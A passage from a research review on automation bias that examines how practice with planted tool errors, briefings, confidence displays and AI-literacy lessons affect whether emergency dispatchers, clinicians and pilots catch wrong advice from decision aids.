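Practice with wrong diagnoses made students check diagnoses, and practice with missed alarms made them watch the readings between alarms. Neither kind of practice produced the other habit. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training cover each function of an aid and the ways it can fail. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) similarly link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. In *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) studied the direction of an aid's errors in a simulated drone task.

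About four in five alerts that Copenhagen's dispatchers received in ordinary service were false, so they had plenty of practice with that kind of error. If the Berlin results apply to them, this practice would have taught them to doubt alerts but not to keep looking for a cardiac arrest when no alert appeared. The transcription app in Seattle's ambulances can likewise make wrong entries or leave things out. A paramedic who has practised only with wrong entries might carefully read every drug name the app extracted but never check whether it missed one.

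It is harder to say how narrowly an exercise has to define each type of error. The Berlin experiments compared two functions that need different checks, but did not test whether practice with a false alert for a seizure helps with a false alert for a drunk man asleep at a party. If every situation needed separate practice, no service could run enough sessions.

The habit of checking may carry over from one kind of error to the other. In the spacecraft, watching for a missed fault and verifying a diagnosis were separate jobs. On a call about a collapsed adult, a dispatcher can catch both a false alert and a missed arrest by asking the same two questions about consciousness and breathing. A dispatcher who learns to ask them whatever the screen shows has one habit for both errors. An exercise would still need to include both errors, because a dispatcher who has only seen false alerts may learn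 to ask the questions only after an alert.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the earlier research and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice". It found both problems in experts as well as beginners. Manzey also co-wrote the Berlin experiments, so any disagreement between the review and those experiments is not between rival groups of researchers.

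The conflict is partly over the word "prevented". Two of the 44 students with an early failure still followed the final wrong diagnosis, so the training did not prevent the error, though it seems to have made it less common. Simple practice also differs from practice with failures, because someone who uses a tool that keeps being right is practising accepting its advice. Manzey and colleagues (2012) even cite the review when they suggest giving operators experience of failures in training.

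Training appears to reduce some errors, so the review's wording would be wrong if it meant that training has no effect at all. The best evidence is the drop in omission errors at the first missed alarm. The evidence on commission errors is weaker, since the 2010 result was borderline and missed alarms in training did not make students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. An emergency service could reasonably expect practice with tool failures to reduce the kinds of error it covers. Completing the training would not be a good reason to drop another safeguard, such as a second person who reviews nurse-line transfers.

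Seeing a tool fail also does not always make people more cautious with it later. In the Georgia Tech evacuation, even the volunteers who had just watched the robot get lost followed it. Unlike the Berlin students, they had not spent hours learning how to check the machine, and they had little time to learn in a smoke-filled hallway.

People may also encounter errors without recognising them. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

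| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these cases right, which supports the review's claim about experts. The result is weaker evidence about practising with failures, because the experiment began by building up trust. In the Berlin study, by contrast, a failed repair or the experimenter's feedback showed students that the aid had been wrong. A dispatch exercise that plants five errors and never reveals them would be closer to the radiologists' experience, which is a strong reason to hold the debrief.

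### Better calibrated or only more suspicious

Practising with a tool that makes mistakes could reduce commission errors by making people reject more advice, both correct and incorrect. To rule that out, researchers have to count how often people reject correct advice, and compare the counts from before and after the training or with those from a comparison group. The Berlin papers on missed alarms and early failures do not report how often people rejected correct advice.

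Suppose that before an exercise, dispatchers reject 40% of a tool's wrong advice and 10% of its right advice. Afterwards, they reject 80% of the wrong advice. The table shows two ways this could happen for yes-or-no decisions. In the last column, the dispatchers need less suspicion to reject advice but are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

| | Before | After, better calibrated | After, only more suspicious |
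|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Right advice rejected | 10% | 10% | 43% |
| Correct decisions if the tool is right 75% of the time | 78% | 88% | 63% |
| Correct decisions if the tool is right 95% of the time | 88% | 90% | 59% |

An evaluation that counted only commission errors would give both outcomes the same excellent score. But in the last column, the exercise has done harm because responders reject correct advice. The harm is greater with the better tool, which gives more correct advice to reject.

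Some results suggest that the Berlin students did not become suspicious of everything. Missed alarms in training did not make them check diagnoses more, though a general distrust of the aid probably would have. Students who experienced an early failure also took no longer, on average, to accept or reject a diagnosis. In the experiment with the warning alone, students who checked most of the necessary readings still ordered the right repair almost every time the aid was right, so checking didn't lead them to reject good advice. However, none of these students had yet seen the aid fail.

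In the simulated spacecraft, however, the readings always showed whether a diagnosis was right, so it was easy to check the aid without wrongly rejecting its correct diagnoses. A caller's answers are often ambiguous. If a frightened son says his father is "sort of breathing", a dispatcher who is suspicious of the tool may treat that as evidence against a correct alert. Practising with a tool that makes mistakes could therefore do more harm on emergency calls than in the simulation, even if it produces the same amount of checking.

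People who see a machine make a mistake can also come to trust it too little. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025) cites research in which people abandoned an algorithm more readily than a human forecaster after seeing both make the same errors, even though the algorithm was more accurate overall. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect tool is, perhaps because they expected it to be perfect. If responders already underestimate a tool's reliability, seeing more failures could make their estimates even less accurate.

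*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (March 2026) examines how sensitive and how well calibrated people's estimates of a decision-support system's reliability are. Sensitive estimates go up when reliability goes up, and calibrated estimates match the actual reliability. The study varied how much experience people had with the system and how noticeable its errors were. The invented cardiac-arrest tool's alerts are correct 90% of the time on clear lines and 30% on noisy ones. After a harsh exercise, a dispatcher might estimate 70% and 10%. Those estimates would be sensitive, because they reflect the full 60-point difference between clear and noisy lines, but poorly calibrated, because both are 20 points too low.

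A dispatch centre can detect this by asking dispatchers for the two estimates before and after the exercise. If both drop by the same amount, dispatchers have mainly learned that the software is bad. If only the estimate for noisy lines drops, they have probably learned where it fails.

The number of planted errors also affects the result. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that people may do worse with a tool than without one once its reliability falls below about 70% to 75%. Five errors in 20 calls makes the simulated software 75% reliable, at the top of that range, so dispatchers who trust it less by the end may be judging it accurately. However, the Swedish dispatch software was within that range and still improved decisions, so the threshold is not fixed.

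### How long the effect lasts

In the experiments on missed alarms and early failures, participants practised and were tested on the same day. The longest version of the 2010 experiment lasted about two hours. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects develop over months or years at work and that researchers have to compress them into hours in a laboratory.

The evidence that the benefit lasts is mixed, even over two hours. Students who experienced an early failure kept checking more than the others, but nearly all the difference in commission errors came from the shorter sessions. The groups are too small to show whether the benefit lasted.

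The effect of an error may have more time to fade with a real tool than in an exercise. A tool that is right 98% of the time gives about 49 pieces of good advice for each bad one. If trust recovers after roughly 20 good ones, as it did in Berlin, it will usually recover before the next error. It matters more whether responders keep checking the tool's advice until then.

A service could find out how long the effects of practice last by retesting staff after one, three and six months. It should test different people each time, because a test with planted errors also gives staff practice with the tool's failures, as the first missed alarm did for the warned students in Berlin. If a centre tested the same 20 dispatchers three times, good results at six months might only show that the three-month test had refreshed their memory.

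If a single failure can restore the habit, a centre may not need to repeat the whole exercise as a refresher. It could instead give each dispatcher one simulated call every month or two in which the tool misses an arrest, followed by a short explanation. This is a guess from a laboratory result, so the centre should first try it with half its staff and compare them with the rest.

### When an update changes the tool's errors

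A software update can make last year's practice irrelevant. The danger is greatest when staff can see what the update improved but not what it made worse. Suppose a vendor raises the alert threshold of software like Copenhagen's to reduce false alerts. The first column below uses rates from the Copenhagen trial, and the second uses invented rates.

| In 10,000 calls | Before the update | After the update |
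|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 56 | 46 |
| False alerts | 258 | 80 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 18% | 37% |
| Cardiac arrests with no alert | 10 | 20 |

Dispatchers would soon notice that the alerts had become more reliable and would have good reason to take them more seriously. They would be much less likely to notice that the software now missed twice as many arrests. Those who had practised only with false alerts would be badly prepared for these misses.

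Staff cannot be expected to notice small changes in a tool's reliability by themselves. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 60 people used an aid that started at 75% or 90% reliability and, in some conditions, silently lost 5% or 10%. It examines how likely people were to have reported a change after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials.

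A small drop in a tool's reliability is hard to detect, even for someone who counts every error. If reliability falls from 90% to 85%, the expected number of errors in 100 decisions rises from ten to 15. A dispatcher who reported a problem whenever the tool made 15 or more errors in 100 decisions would catch the decline only about 54% of the time, and would also report a problem about 7% of the time when reliability was still 90%. Most dispatchers would do worse, because they don't learn the outcome of every call.

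The service therefore has to look for changes in the software before staff encounter them. It can run the same past calls through the old and new versions and pick out those with different results. Calls that used to trigger a correct alert and no longer do should go into a short practice session before the update goes live. If the set contains too few rare cases, such as cardiac arrests reported by callers who speak little English, the service will need to add more, or it may wrongly conclude that nothing has changed.

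Dispatchers also need practice after an update that fixes errors. Those who have practised with a tool that fails on noisy lines may keep overriding its correct alerts on those lines after the vendor has fixed the problem. Their practice session should replay calls that the old version got wrong and the new version gets right.

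## Briefings, confidence displays and team drills

There are other ways to shape trust besides practice with a tool's mistakes. A supervisor can brief a whole shift on what the software tends to get wrong. The software can display a confidence level with each piece of advice, and crews can practise sharing information so that anyone who knows a recommendation is wrong speaks up in time.

### A briefing and a drill with a simulated drone

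Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested a briefing about an AI's limits and a drill in sharing information. They recruited 60 people aged 18 to 33 from Arizona State University and the surrounding area, not through an emergency service. Participants worked in pairs with a supposed AI pilot to photograph ground targets from a simulated drone, with one person planning the route and the other operating the camera. The pilot was actually a hidden person who followed a script and communicated by text chat.

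Teams had to pass information quickly to get a good photograph. The navigator sent the pilot the restrictions for each target, the pilot and photographer agreed on height and speed, and the photographer then told the others whether the photograph was good. Ten teams received each kind of training.

| Training | Slides | 40-minute practice mission |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Controls, roles and basic communication | The pilot waits 60 seconds before sending or requesting missing information |
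| Trust calibration | Also warn that the AI is still in development, makes mistakes and requires persistence | The pilot replies late, and a researcher says it may be malfunctioning and asks the team to resend the message |
| Coordination | Also explain what information each teammate has and encourage sharing it | The pilot waits only 20 seconds |

The trust-calibration training was therefore mostly a briefing, though it included one scripted malfunction.

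Every team then flew five 40-minute missions. Nothing went wrong in the first. Over the next four, the pilot failed three times. It kept asking for information it had already received, it applied the wrong speed and height, and in a simulated cyberattack it flew towards an enemy location while reporting that it was on course. The equipment also failed several times, for instance when all the screens went dark.

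Teams with coordination training overcame more of the AI's failures than teams with standard training did (p = .024), but briefed teams did no better than the standard ones. None of the training made a significant difference to equipment failures. The researchers had expected the briefing to help with the AI's failures and the drill to help with the equipment's. The coordination teams also photographed targets more efficiently than the standard teams (p = .007).

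The result for AI failures is promising but tentative. Each kind of training had only ten teams with three failures each, or 30 failures in total, and the researchers had not predicted the benefit. They also compared the drill with standard training, so the result does not show that the drill worked better than the briefing.

After the first and last missions, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trusted the pilot" on a five-point scale. By the end, the briefed teams gave higher ratings than the standard teams (p = .002) and the coordination teams (p = .049). Training had no significant effect on responses to a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence.

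Trust may not have helped the briefed teams because they had few ways to act on it. Only the pilot could fly the drone, so people who doubted the pilot could either keep working with it or give up. In two of the pilot's three failures, the remedy was to keep sending accurate information until it understood. Teams with coordination training had spent a mission with a pilot that promptly requested missing information, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that the habit of sending information early helped these teams. The briefed teams had been told to persist, but this did not measurably improve how they handled the failures.

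A briefing about the software's limits could matter more in a dispatch centre, because a dispatcher can reject an alert. The briefing would still have to tell dispatchers what to do when they doubt the software, such as asking the caller again about breathing.

### What a drill might look like in a dispatch centre

In the Swedish dispatch centres, the nurse who took a call may have information that the software lacks. An instructor could build a drill around this by giving each nurse one fact about a waiting patient that is missing from the written record. The dispatcher then sees the software's recommendation and chooses which patient gets the ambulance. The instructor notes whether the nurse mentions the fact before the ambulance leaves.

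Johnson and colleagues scored communication by dividing the number of times people offered information by the number of times they requested it. The coordination teams scored higher than both other groups. But a crew could raise this score by offering useless information, so a dispatch drill should record whether the decisive fact arrived in time. In some cases that fact should support the software's choice. Otherwise nurses may learn to speak up only when they disagree, and dispatchers may treat any comment from a nurse as a reason to override.

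New users may also benefit from being taught when to consult a tool instead of working it out for themselves. *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simulated logistics task, people who received early guidance on using an AI partner formed more robust teams than people who learned at their own pace.

### Why trust that survives failures may not be calibrated

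Johnson and colleagues interpreted the briefed teams' steady trust ratings as a sign of better calibration. That may be right, since people who expect a few failures and then see a few have no reason to change their minds. But ratings can also stay steady when trust is too high or too low throughout.

Suppose two dispatchers expect 80% of alerts to be correct, both before and after a month with new software. At the first dispatcher's centre 80% of alerts are correct, but at the second's only 50% are. Both dispatchers kept their trust despite the software's failures, but only the first dispatcher's trust is calibrated. A rating of "I trusted the pilot" doesn't distinguish calibrated trust from trust that merely persisted. The coordination teams trusted the pilot less by the end, and after three failures their view may have been the more accurate one.

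People can also keep trusting a machine for reasons that have little to do with its record. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), some people who worked with a poorly performing robot still reported high trust in it. One explained, "It is probably right, it is very technological".

Frequent small successes can have the same effect. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes a computer model, with no human participants, in which a bad event affects trust 1.5 times as much as a good one. The gains still outweighed the losses in every scenario, and the unreliable robot produced the highest trust and the worst performance. In a simplified example where each success adds one point of trust and each failure removes 1.5, trust rises on average whenever the tool is right more than 60% of the time, so a dispatcher whose trust worked that way would become more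 confident over time in software that was wrong on every third call.

A better test of a briefing is therefore whether dispatchers' estimates of the tool's accuracy move towards its measured accuracy. For some tools, a successful briefing would lower trust and keep it low.

### Presenting the same robot as a person, a partner or a rival

How a briefing describes the tool also shapes expectations. Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI as first responders train* (2026) describes a video game in which players respond to a mass-casualty incident by examining victims' vital signs and deciding who needs treatment first. A robot gives them subtle hints. The psychologist Hansol Rheem and his team told one group that a person was operating the robot remotely, a second that it was an AI collaborator, and a third that it was an AI competitor.

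The group that believed a human was operating the robot had the largest learning gain, although Rheem had expected those who believed the robot was autonomous to learn most. The human-operator group also gave the robot credit for its successes and found its intentions clearer, while the collaborator group was more inclined to blame it for failures. Rheem's explanation is that people expect near-perfect answers from an AI, so they are disappointed when it gives only a hint and start to ignore its advice.

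This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The collaborator group and the group that believed a person was controlling the robot both paid more attention to its messages than the competitor group did. Ignoring the robot therefore does not easily explain why the collaborators learned less than the second group.

The university's account gives no sample size, scores or statistical tests, and it doesn't describe the participants as responders. It is also unclear whether the robot's hints were ever wrong. The learning gain was in triage skill, which can improve even if participants get no better at deciding when to follow the robot.

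Related work by the same laboratory comes closer to answering that question. *Enhancing Mass Casualty Triage Training Through Human-AI Collaboration* outlines an experiment with ten simulated victims, in which the robot either helped the player or just followed along. The researchers planned to examine whether people relied on its help more in difficult cases and whether reliance predicted better performance, but the abstract gives no results. A companion abstract, *Seeing Robots as Teammates*, is about players' engagement and satisfaction.

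Although an emergency service can't tell its staff that software is a person, it could say that the tool offers hints they must combine with their own observations. The service could use planted errors to test whether this wording makes responders more selective or just more forgiving of a bad tool.

### Lessons about how AI works

Many employers now offer general AI-literacy training, which explains how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested the effect of such training on reliance with 36 Estonian school students aged 18 or 19. A randomly chosen half read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The others read only a general introduction. All the students then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles,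 four right and four wrong.

| | AI-literacy text | General introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Wrong advice followed | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Gap | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

The text did not significantly reduce how often students followed wrong advice, but it made them reject correct advice almost twice as often (36.8% versus 19.1%, p = .025).

The study's design probably exaggerates how much correct advice people reject. Students had to accept or reject ChatGPT's answer before solving the puzzle themselves, and the researchers removed that answer from the choices of anyone who rejected it. A student who rejected the answer in order to work through the puzzle first could not then agree with ChatGPT. Dispatchers can check an alert before following it, so an exercise should let them do so.

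The students' extra reading also took less than four minutes on average, though short texts have sometimes worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short warning that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Chiang and Yin told people when to be suspicious, which may be more useful than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes.

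A longer and more practical lesson had encouraging results in a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. In the workshop, pupils predicted whether a chatbot would answer a question satisfactorily, tried the question, judged the answer and revised the question if necessary. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question, and three of these questions left out information the chatbot needed.

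Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the incomplete questions, compared with 66.7% among the other pupils. They accepted good questions about as often as the others (74.4% and 79.2%), so their extra caution was mostly limited to the incomplete ones. After using an incomplete question, they asked the chatbot a follow-up 59.2% of the time, while the other pupils did so 27.9% of the time. They were also better at distinguishing good answers from poor ones.

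The comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because timetables determined which classes attended the workshop. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test. Clerc and colleagues also measured skill at repairing a conversation with a chatbot, which a dispatcher cannot use on a cardiac-arrest alert. The workshop's method could still work for dispatchers, who could predict which recorded calls the software will misjudge, see its output and discuss why their predictions were right or wrong.

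People can still be misled by wrong advice after extensive training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average.

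That trial had no untrained group, so the physicians might have done even worse without their training. Still, its results show that a course certificate doesn't prove someone will catch the tool's mistakes. Self-assessment is no better evidence. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found no correlation between computer science students' self-reported AI literacy and how they relied on AI. Puppart and Aru's students also felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT after reading the text that made them reject more of its correct answers.

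### How stated confidence should guide reliance

A tool that displays a confidence level with each recommendation can give responders a reason to treat one recommendation differently from the next, which a general lesson cannot do. The confidence level helps only if it is accurate. For example, about 80% of the recommendations made with 80% confidence should be correct.

A tool that displays the wrong accuracy can lead people to rely on it too much or too little. Suppose a paramedic and an injury tool each judge whether a patient needs a trauma centre. If they make their mistakes independently and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the paramedic should follow the tool whenever it is more likely to be right than they are. If the tool is right 70% of the time, a paramedic who is right 75% of the time should not defer to it, but would if it displayed an accuracy of 80%. A less experienced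 colleague who is right 65% of the time should defer to it, but wouldn't if it displayed only 60%.

The threshold changes when one mistake is much worse than the other, which is why even a doubtful cardiac-arrest alert justifies another question.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when the displayed confidence is wrong. In their first experiment, 126 people in three equal groups guessed which city a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence differed between groups.

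| AI's average stated confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' adoption of its advice | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Gain in accuracy | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

A confidence figure that matched the AI's actual accuracy produced the largest gain. Participants rejected too much correct advice from the underconfident AI and accepted too much wrong advice from the overconfident one. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one recognised the miscalibration.

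In a second experiment with 126 participants, the researchers told people whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or accurate. Participants also learned the right answer after each practice task and saw the AI's overall results. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, and people accepted less wrong advice from the overconfident AI. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, and the added information did not significantly improve the overall outcome.

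Participants had apparently concluded that an AI with a misleading confidence figure must also give bad advice. Their average trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was 4.4, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, although its accuracy was the same. Li and colleagues ran the experiments one after the other, so some of this difference could reflect differences between the participants. The result is still a useful warning for anyone writing a briefing. A dispatcher told only that "the software is overconfident" has to guess how much to discount its advice, and a statement such as "when it shows 80%, it is right about 70% of the time" would give them a specific correction.

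### Language models that sound certain

Language models can express certainty through their wording as well as through percentages. If a chatbot writes "this patient clearly needs a trauma centre", the word "clearly" signals high confidence even with no number on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but it found no study that tested this directly.

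Another approach takes the confidence figure from a source other than the model that gave the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. Each physician assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

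Physicians with the additional information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial is better evidence for a confidence display than the photograph experiments are, because its participants were professionals and the advice came from a recent language model. But it tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the gain.

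The overall score also cannot show whether physicians became more selective about when to rely on the advice. If all the improvement came from the three cases where the advice contained errors, physicians gained about 15 points on those. They might instead have gained more on those cases and lost some accuracy on the other three by doubting correct advice.

Errors inserted by researchers may be easier for other models to detect than errors a language model makes itself. Models trained on similar material may also miss the same errors, so all three could approve a mistake and display a green light. An ambulance service should therefore test such a rating on cases its own tool got wrong and check how often the light was green.

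### Calibrating before an incident

A confidence display requires responders to adjust their reliance on the tool during an emergency. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found strong resistance to that idea in a preliminary study with three pilots. Two flew for German airlines, and the third, a former fighter pilot, regularly tested passenger aircraft.

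Pilots in one study discussed two mock-ups of a tool for choosing where to land after a passenger has a heart attack. One showed a table of nearby airports and marked warnings, such as a storm on the route. The other ranked the airports and recommended one. When the researchers asked one pilot about the risk that the system had missed something, he said that if he had to keep that risk in mind he would not use the system, because it would occupy him more than making the decision himself.

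All three would use the system only if they could rely on it. One estimated that he had experienced four or five diversions in 12 years. He doubted that pilots would accept a tool they used only for diversions, and wanted to use it on ordinary flights first. Pilots also think about alternative airports long before they need one, so a tool that helps with that planning would give them time to learn what it does well.

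Incident commanders are in a similar position, since a commander may go years without a chemical fire. They could learn a decision-support tool's error rates at routine incidents and in exercises, rather than first using it with a crew inside a burning plant.

The pilots' demand for guaranteed trustworthiness is harder to satisfy, because no current AI tool comes with such a guarantee. The demand is also in tension with other things they said. One of the airline pilots insisted that "we never trust something blindly" and that they always check. The pilots seem to accept familiar checks but reject having to work out in an emergency whether a tool deserves trust at all. Three interviews are too few to show that pilots in general agree, and Storath and colleagues present the findings as work in progress.

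Routine use may also leave commanders poorly prepared for rare incidents. Software that is right about 95% of kitchen fires may be much less accurate on chemical fires, and a commander who has used it successfully for a year may still trust it heavily there. Commanders would also need to practice on rare incidents, including some with errors planted in the software's advice.

### Showing confidence at the moment of decision

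A confidence display may help because no briefing can identify in advance which recommendation will be wrong. A dispatcher may know that alerts are less reliable on noisy lines but still misjudge how much the noise on a particular call affects the software. A well-calibrated display could show how reliable the alert is for that call.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people who saw the AI's confidence levels followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Questions from the AI that prompted people to think about the decision had a similar benefit. But the Swedish dispatchers followed high-confidence and low-confidence recommendations almost equally often.

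Adding information to the display doesn't reliably help people tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people followed 67.8% of right advice with a simpler display and 77.4% with a richer one. But they also followed more of the wrong advice, up from 56.2% to 64.6%. The gap between the two rates grew only from 11.6 to 12.8 points, so the richer display mostly made people more likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong.

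Colours can have unintended effects too. One of Storath and colleagues' pilots thought the green cells in the ranked list might cause over-trust. Another said that a lot of green beside his chosen airport would give him a good feeling. The pilot who worried about complacency also pointed out that a certified system could help defend a decision in court, which gives people a reason to follow a green recommendation even if they privately doubt it.

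Preparation and a live confidence display can support each other. Before a shift, a dispatch centre could agree on one action for each level of confidence. When a recommendation had low confidence, for example, the dispatcher would always ask the nurse for one fact about each patient before choosing. Dispatchers would practise the rule until the display's colour alone reminded them of it. During live work, they would then have to recognise a colour and make a familiar check, which is much closer to what the pilots were willing to do.

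The centre could test this by giving all its dispatchers the same display but teaching only half of them the rule at first. The rule would be working if, in a later exercise with known answers, the trained dispatchers rejected more of the wrong low-confidence recommendations than the others did and still followed the right ones.
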